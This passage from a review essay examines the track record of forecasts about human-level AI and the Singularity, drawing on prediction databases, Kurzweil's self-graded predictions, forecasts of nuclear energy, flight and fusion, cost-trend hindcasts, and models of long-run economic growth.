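Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table shows his results, with median dates that AI Impacts calculated from its own version of the data. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) work directly on machines with broad, human-like ability.

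| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look different, but the last column is based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. It is also unclear why AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than their colleagues do. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts expects this self-selection to make experts' dates somewhat too early.

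### Who got into the sample

AI Impacts cleaned the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some missing predictions. These changes cut the list from 95 predictions to 65, but the median date, calculated by Armstrong's method, stayed at 2030.

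Even after cleaning, the sample was not representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

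People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, since a prediction that AI is far off rarely makes an interesting article. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias makes the median public prediction less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer.

The famous early predictions may have been unusual even among experts. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Only 17 of the 63 respondents expected AI at the level of an adult human within twenty years, while 26 thought it would take more than fifty. The early optimism had begun to fade by then, so the poll cannot show what most researchers believed in 1960. But the experts of 1973 were much less optimistic than the *Life* article suggests.

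### Two folk claims about forecasters

Armstrong and Sotala used the database to test two popular explanations for bad predictions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is close to the roughly 17 per cent expected by chance if the dates were spread evenly over the surrounding sixty years. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

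The second claim is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that nobody can prove them wrong for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this claim. Of the predictions they had labelled expert, 21 of 62 gave a wait of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the other 33. The result holds in both groups, so it does not depend on the misread column.

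There is much less evidence that experts have always predicted human-level AI in about twenty years. Most of the predictions in the database were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence of long-run habits. The six from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser reports only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, and senior researchers spent part of it warning their colleagues not to promise too much. The database therefore shows a few very optimistic early predictions, hardly any for a long period, and then a large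 number from the 1990s onwards, rather than experts repeating the same twenty-year prediction for sixty years.

Even if forecasters always predicted the same wait for AI, their predictions might be reasonable. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that some reasonable probability distributions look the same after time has passed. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. AI then has about a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next twenty years. If ten years pass without it, the forecaster will again give it about a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next twenty.

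Whether it makes sense to keep predicting the same wait depends on what AI still needs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where steady work and money bring the goal closer, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could say when that would happen. A constant wait is reasonable if AI needs an insight that could come at any time, but not for someone who expects AI when computers reach a fixed speed, because that date should get closer every year.

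Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had predicted about as long a wait for AI as the rest, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts showed that this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures would then be ten-year predictions, though these made up only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the whole set, even if forecasters' habits have not changed. If the two sets have similar waits, the older and newer predictions probably differ.

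AI Impacts found that forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI. It counts this against current forecasting methods if the earlier predictions failed.

### Kurzweil's scorecards

Most forecasters in the database gave a single date, so nobody can score them until that date passes. Kurzweil made hundreds of smaller, intermediate predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

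Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, accepting any that had come true by 2011. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results of a similar later exercise. The grading categories do not match exactly, but this difference is too small to explain the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the outsiders'.

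| | Kurzweil on 2009 | Volunteers on 2009 | Volunteers on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or true | 78% | 27% | 12% |
| Essentially correct, or weakly true | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | – | 11% | 10% |
| Partly correct, or weakly false | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Wrong, or false | 2% | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil judged his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their pockets and wore music players as pins. He called some predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Outside reviewers were harsher. According to The New Atlantis, the journalist Alex Knapp found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong.

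The volunteers rated 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true, which is still respectable because many of the predictions were specific and vaguer ones could have scored higher. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the result supported Kurzweil's model of exponential trends in computing more than his judgement, since his grading of his own predictions suggests that he does not learn much from his mistakes.

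Kurzweil's score fell to 24 per cent for his predictions about 2019. Many of the misses concerned virtual reality, such as three-dimensional phone calls so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. These misses are a good reason to doubt his detailed pictures of life in 2029, but a weaker reason to doubt his date for human-level AI, which depends more on computing than on what people choose to buy. His claim about 2045 also depends on what happens after human-level AI, which these scores cannot test.

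### What a failed date proves

Chess is the clearest case in the table of a predicted event that happened later than forecast. By 1990, the computer chess champion that Simon and Newell had predicted was 22 years overdue. Kurzweil had written in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Simon and Newell's missed date was no reason to reject Kurzweil's prediction, because he based it on decades of data on computing power that they did not have.

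Until something happens for the first time, every predicted date that has passed will have been wrong, whether or not the thing is possible. An unbroken run of missed dates therefore cannot show that human-level AI is impossible. But the years without it do lower the probability that it will arrive soon, by an amount that one can calculate.

The pioneers' predictions were wrong by decades, and later forecasters disagreed with one another by decades. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any AI timeline. This applies to late dates as well as early ones, so the record doesn't support a sceptic who is sure that AI is a century away.

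The record also gives some reason to suspect that published dates are too early. The first predictions were too early, and people who expect early dates are more likely to publish them. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the short-range forecasts it checked for 2025 also overestimated progress, though it warns that optimists are more likely to make notable predictions. A reader could reasonably add some years to a published date for these reasons, but they do not justify concluding that the predicted event will never happen.

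How much an old failed prediction counts against a new forecast depends on whether both rest on the same reasoning. Many AI pioneers thought chess was the key to intelligence in general, and that scientists would soon work out how people think. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Shannon saw weaknesses in the pioneers' reasoning before any of the predicted dates had passed. Muehlhauser thinks someone who had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time would probably have sided with Shannon, though he admits this is easier to say in hindsight.

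Recent forecasters rely on different evidence from earlier ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasting models based on computing trends predict AGI in the 2030s. They think trends in computation, investment and the performance of larger AI models have predictive value. We can learn almost nothing about those trends from the failure of a 1960s theory about chess.

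Moravec is a more troubling precedent. Unlike Simon, he projected the growth of computing power to the point where machines would match his estimate of the human brain's computing power. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes that his hardware forecast held up, but humanlike ability did not arrive by 2010. Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that such arguments work only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and that forecasters often omit this step. Anyone who now derives a date from computing power has to explain why more computation will produce the missing abilities this time. Forecasters now have better evidence on that question than Moravec did, because they can measure how AI systems improve with more computation. But Sarma and colleagues also found that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check its calibration against, so nobody yet knows how far to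 trust the dates from the newer methods.

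## How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the outcome. But people have been forecasting other technologies for more than a century, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Eminent scientists dismissed nuclear energy and powered flight, and each arrived within ten years. Experts on fusion power expected success far too soon.

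### Nuclear energy, flight and fusion

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a sound reason, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed. The few hits released energy, but the apparatus used far more.

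Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way around the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before in Rutherford's laboratory, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it as they do protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard patented this chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain it. He tried several, and by December 1938 he was ready to give up the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. A reactor in Chicago achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

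Rutherford was right that protons were not a practical way to get power from atoms, but he extended his conclusion to every possible method. Szilard identified the correct mechanism, but nobody could have used his theory to predict a date, because it depended on an element he had failed to find. A forecaster who relied on the record would have sided with Rutherford, since nobody had yet got useful power out of an atom.

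Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, argued in 1901 that a flying machine big enough to carry a person would need some new material or source of power. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so a heavy machine can fly if it has a light engine powerful enough to make it go faster. The Wright brothers measured the lift of about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel, built their own petrol engine, and flew in December 1903.

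Newcomb was an expert on the motion of the planets, but others knew much more about flight. The engineer Octave Chanute, who had published a survey of earlier flying machines in 1894, thought the problem could be solved. He treated the failures as evidence of what was wrong with each design, which is more useful than counting them. But even the people closest to success were bad at predicting when it would come. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years.

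Fusion, by contrast, has taken longer than experts predicted. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90 per cent certain that its ZETA machine had produced fusion, but his colleagues had to withdraw the claim within months. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel (3.15 megajoules against 2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

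The fusion scientists had no doubt that fusion was possible, because it powers the Sun and the hydrogen bomb, but they underestimated how hard it would be to hold a very hot gas steady. Progress also depended on funding. In 1976, American planners gave different dates for different budgets and warned that on the smallest budget a working power plant might never be built. If a forecast assumes funding that nobody provides, a missed date does not simply mean that the forecast failed.

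### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

Scientists were on both sides of the argument about nuclear energy, so the case does not show whether to trust them. It shows only that one physicist had considered a mechanism that another had left out. People also remember mistaken predictions more than correct ones, as with the best-known predictions about AI. Few people quote the many physicists who correctly dismissed claims of cold fusion in 1989.

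According to Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, most arguments about whether long-range forecasting can be done rely on a few examples picked to support the writer's view, either forecasts that look prescient or forecasts that failed badly. Measuring how often a method works requires choosing forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then counting the hits and misses.

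### Extending a cost trend

Technology costs are a good way to test forecasts because people have recorded them for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers the cost records of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. The trends differ enormously. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

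Farmer and Lafond used a model called a **random walk with drift**. It works with the logarithm of the cost, so that equal percentage changes become equal steps:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

Here *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a standard deviation of *σ*. For transistors, *μ* was −0.50, so the cost fell by about 39 per cent a year, and *σ* was 0.24. Shocks have a permanent effect in this model, so after a bad year the cost carries on from its new, higher level. Someone who fits a straight line to the data assumes instead that the cost will return to the line.

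To make a forecast, one averages the yearly changes over the last *m* years and assumes that the cost will keep changing at that rate. The forecast for *τ* years ahead can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks.** Each year adds a shock with variance *σ*², so after *τ* years they add up to a variance of *σ*²*τ*.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average over *m* years has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after *τ* years the error is *τ* times as large and its variance is *τ*² times as large, or *σ*²*τ*²/*m*.

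The expected squared error is therefore *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). The table shows its square root, the typical size of the error, in multiples of *σ*.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, the two terms in the expected error are equal. Beyond that point, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the trend.

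Farmer and Lafond tested the model by **hindcasting**, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They based each forecast on the five most recent yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew as the forecasts extended further ahead, roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the larger errors to shocks that tend to persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. When they added this effect to the model, it matched the errors well, but they had chosen the strength of the effect to produce that match, and direct estimates from the individual technologies suggested a weaker one.

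These errors are easier to judge as dates. Suppose someone has five years of data on transistors and forecasts their cost 20 years ahead. By the simple formula, the typical error is a factor of 11. At the average rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 22,000 over the same period, so the forecaster would be wrong by only about five years about when it reaches a given level, or seven years if squared errors are twice as large. Dates are much harder to forecast when a trend is slow and erratic. For solar modules, which improve more slowly relative to their shocks, the error is about 15 years even by the simple formula.

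The study's main weakness is how it chose the technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 because their costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They chose using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore shows how well trends predict the costs of technologies that turned out to improve, but is less useful for recognising such a technology early. Even for the 53 technologies they kept, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

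A more causal model improved forecasts only slightly. Wright's law says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, because manufacturers gain experience. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested it against five other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised Moore's law, which predicts costs from the date alone, came close behind. Production often grows exponentially, and when it does, the two formulas make nearly the same prediction.

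### Trends against experts

Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, but they did not compare expert forecasts with their model's. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a best guess and a range of likely values. The researchers checked these forecasts and those of four models against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models were based on time, and others on how much of the technology people had installed.

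| | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecast ranges (5th to 95th percentile) | The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often |
| Central forecasts | The models' were closer for five of the six technologies |
| Direction of error | Both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six |

The experts' main fault was overconfidence, which made their ranges too narrow. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence.

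This is the best direct evidence here that the record can beat expert judgement, but the study is small. Its forecasts looked no more than ten years ahead, and the six technologies are not independent tests, because the same climate policies and growing markets affected many of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre that took part in the work, reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models do better in most cases.

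Both methods underestimated progress, which should concern anyone who relies on the outside view to correct excessive optimism. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and social change had altered the whole energy sector, so past rates of improvement were too slow to predict later ones. Such changes are a problem for both sides of the Singularity argument, because the average rate of improvement could rise if machines take over research or fall if funding runs out.

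Experts may do better if researchers ask them to describe a technology rather than forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers use these ratings to choose a reference class of similar past technologies, then base their projection on how quickly the costs of those technologies fell. When they tried this on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

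### Scoring the futurists

Predictions about the Singularity are usually broader than forecasts of cost in dollars per watt, and they look further ahead. Muehlhauser searched for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Some were clear enough to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, where it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

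We may learn little from even a clear forecast if the forecaster did not say how confident they were, because nobody can check their calibration. The difficulty of the predictions also matters. Muehlhauser wanted to compare forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend, but he could rarely do so with the older exercises. Many of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

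Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned another attempt from a small research company, Arb Research. Arb graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. These men became famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future, so choosing them reduces one kind of bias. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their essays, books and interviews. The results below come from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* and cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column shows his figures recalculated by a stricter rule.

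| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he was wrong that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke made the same mistake about fusion as the physicists. In 1960 he imagined factories using cheap thermonuclear power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein did far worse on harder predictions, getting one right and 16 wrong.

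Karnofsky thinks these records are respectable for writers who were mostly guessing, and that today's AI forecasters, who put in far more work, should do at least as well. He has a stake in this conclusion because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history. A stricter grader can judge the same records much more harshly.

Graders have to decide what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as right the claim that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to its fullest. A strict grader would leave this out, because "may well" is compatible with any outcome. Arb also gave credit for a prediction that the effects of pollution would become more apparent, which mostly extends an existing trend. Success with safe predictions like these is no reason to trust the same person's bold ones.

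The results also depend on how graders combine the marks. The 12 per cent "true" for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions is a share of all the volunteers' marks, and different volunteers marked different predictions. Averaging the marks for each prediction first leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions, about 3 per cent, as "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so it also lowers the share rated "false", from 52 per cent to about 30. Kurzweil's record is poor by either method, though not as poor as the 3 per cent figure suggests.

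Graders judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Muehlhauser reads the two men as having been 90 to 95 per cent sure of their forecasts and calls them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that come true nearly half the time. Both points are fair. A 45 per cent hit rate can help someone decide whether to take a forecast of human-level AI seriously, but someone who needs a probability should not use the forecaster's own.

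Detailed knowledge of a field seems to help forecasters, though the evidence again comes from selected cases. In 1995 Bill Gates warned colleagues at Microsoft that web browsers might make the operating system matter much less, which is largely what happened. In 2007 his successor, Steve Ballmer, who also had excellent information about the industry, wrongly said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

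### Smooth curves and first events

The strongest evidence for judging by the record of past predictions comes from cost curves, which can start only once someone has built the technology. In 1933 Rutherford and Szilard had no series of prices for nuclear electricity to extend, and Newcomb had no data on the cost of a passenger mile by air. Cost curves could not have helped forecast either technology until the main question, whether it could be built, was settled. Early forecasts are unreliable even after a technology exists. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that reasonable models could give materially different projections from the same rate of learning, because they made different assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and designs.

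Farmer and Lafond could calculate when solar modules would become cheaper than a rival because both have a price. In their example, the rival's cost starts at a third of solar's and stays constant while solar's falls by about 10 per cent a year, so solar becomes cheaper after about 11 years. The computation used to train AI systems also follows a curve that forecasters can extend, and the hindcasts are a good reason to take such extensions seriously over a decade or so. But to predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation it would take, which can't be worked out from the cost records of 66 other technologies.

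## Economic growth as a historical record

Economic historians can estimate world economic output back to before farming, whereas cost records for a technology begin only once someone has built it. The output record is the longest that bears on the Singularity hypothesis, and it includes two earlier transformations, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. The early figures are rough, mostly estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income.

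### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the economy doubled at regular intervals. He based the outside view he later defended against Yudkowsky on this history.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times faster than hunting |
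| Industry, at first | 58 years | 15 times faster than farming |
| Industry, later | 15 years | 57 times faster than farming |

One can estimate the next mode's doubling time by dividing today's by an earlier speed-up. Fifteen years divided by 267 is about three weeks, and divided by 57 it is about three months. Hanson's best-known estimate, one to two weeks, comes from another version of the model, in which industry is still taking over from farming. In that version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Dividing 6.3 years by the two speed-ups, 246 and 144, gives nine days and 16 days.

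The shorter estimate therefore relies on a growth rate that the world has never sustained. Doubling in 6.3 years requires growth of about 12 per cent a year, and world growth has slowed since the 1960s. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

*Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, tries to date the next jump in growth by counting doublings. With so few cases, the estimate depends on which precedent is used. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so by those precedents the next mode was overdue. Animal brains, however, doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, which would put the next jump around 2075.

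Hanson also proposed a cause for such a jump. He thinks only something that replaces human labour could speed up the whole economy so much, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that did most mental work as well as people would be enough, because factories could turn them out much faster than parents can raise new workers, and their cost would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Under his forecast, growth could jump without machines becoming smarter than people or redesigning themselves, so even a perfect fit to past jumps would be only indirect evidence for Good's loop.

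Hanson had earlier reached a much later date with a different model. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used growth rates since 1750 to estimate a savings fraction. This is roughly the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, scaled up because investors keep only part of what their investments produce. It rose from 34 per cent in 1825 to 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. In the model, growth becomes explosive as the fraction approaches 100 per cent. If the fraction kept rising at about 0.2 percentage points a year, it would reach that level in another 160 years, close to Hanson's estimate of a century and a half.

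He doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward much, because it would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes. Even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, since most of what consumers pay for electricity covers transporting it.

### One continuous acceleration

In Hanson's account, the growth rate is steady within each mode and jumps only rarely, when one mode gives way to the next. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead describes a gradual acceleration. By his figures, the world economy's first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years.

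This is hyperbolic growth, the pattern that most models of an intelligence explosion assume. It results if the economy grows faster as it gets bigger:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*ᴮ

Here *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* sets how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and output never becomes infinite. If *B* is above zero, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2ᴮ, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. As with Chalmers's self-designing computers, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of that time.

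Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to world output since 10,000 BC. It estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. Without the shocks, the first three doublings after 2019 would take about 8, 5.5 and 3.8 years, and infinitely many would fit into 25 years. With the shocks, the median date for the explosion is 2047. Other reasonable choices of data gave medians between 2041 and 2073.

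Economists have a causal explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people.

### What the slowdown does to the argument

The world economy's doubling times stopped getting shorter. The fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years and ended in 1975, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. Growth had begun to fall behind Roodman's curve by the 1960s. By 2019 his fitted equation implied growth of about 7 per cent a year, but the world economy was growing at about 3 per cent.

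Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used the 1960 population model that Thorstad cites to predict a date of Friday 13 November 2026. That day passed without incident, and population growth had already slowed to about 1 per cent a year by 2019.

Christiano still expected the acceleration to resume, though he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He argued that extending forty years of slow growth into the future is no less speculative than extending the longer trend. A reader replied that output had doubled three times since 1965 while the growth rate fell from about 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The reader argued that this had never happened before, so the fastest growth might already be in the past.

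The causal explanation is more useful here than either trend. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers at the old rate. Roodman's curve extends a process that has lost this main link between output and researchers, so its date of 2047 deserves little weight. But machines that could do research would restore the link, because an economy can turn output into machines without waiting for children to grow up. Whether growth would then speed up again depends on how well AI can replace researchers, which can't be estimated from ten thousand years of output figures.

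Roodman did not take the infinity literally, since the Earth's energy and resources limit output. When he changed a related model so that production used up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than it has appeared over the last two centuries. He also found that the fitted model's errors come in long runs, when they should be independent. This is another reason to distrust the model's precise estimates, including the probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever happens.

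Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If this pattern holds, percentage growth in productivity will slow until something raises the yearly amount again, because the same amount is being added to a growing total. Curves that fit much of the same historical data can therefore give very different forecasts for the next fifty years.

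### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, defined an economic singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year. He used a causal model to work out how various economic statistics should change as a singularity approached, then checked these predictions against American data.

The most important quantity in his model is the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily businesses can replace one input with another. If it is above one, businesses keep switching from labour to computers and software as these get cheaper. Information technology then makes up more and more of production, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, businesses still need the scarce inputs, and progress in computing eventually makes little difference to the economy.

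The table shows Nordhaus's six tests. The last column shows how the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* treated the same indicators in its 1 July 2026 update.

| Indicator | Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | Above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Dropped as hard to measure |
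| Productivity growth | Rising | Not met | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Met, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Not met | Dropped because the sign is unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rising | Met, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | Rising | Not met | Dropped as hard to measure |

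Only two of the six tests were positive, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He estimated the dates by extending current trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when owners of capital receive about 80 per cent of income. Their share was about 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. This straight-line method is questionable because the model implies that the process speeds up.

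One of the negative results is also weaker than it looks. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity, but the Stanford researchers think the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall, because each machine would produce more once labour no longer limited production.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson praised the tests as a standard for later work but noted that other economic models of a singularity were possible. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents one in which output becomes infinite in finite time because the economy accumulates both data and capital, and each makes the other more useful. Either alone would produce only finite growth. The model does not rely on Nordhaus's assumption that capital can easily replace labour, so an economy could fail his first test and still be heading for a singularity.

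The Stanford researchers added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. They rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as strong if its average over the past year is higher than about 95 per cent of the values expected had it stayed near its 2010 level. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have only continued to rise along their earlier trends. The most direct measures, growth in output and in productivity, were all neutral.

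### More capable AI, little extra output

AI systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected, including many whose predictions researchers have scored. The effect on economic output has been small so far.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. The total effect was about 0.6 per cent when he included the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more.

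These figures measure what people spend because of AI. The Singularity hypothesis depends on what people produce with AI, which Furman left out of his simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms used AI only lightly or not at all, and they attributed a rise in American productivity growth mainly to changes that began before generative AI spread.

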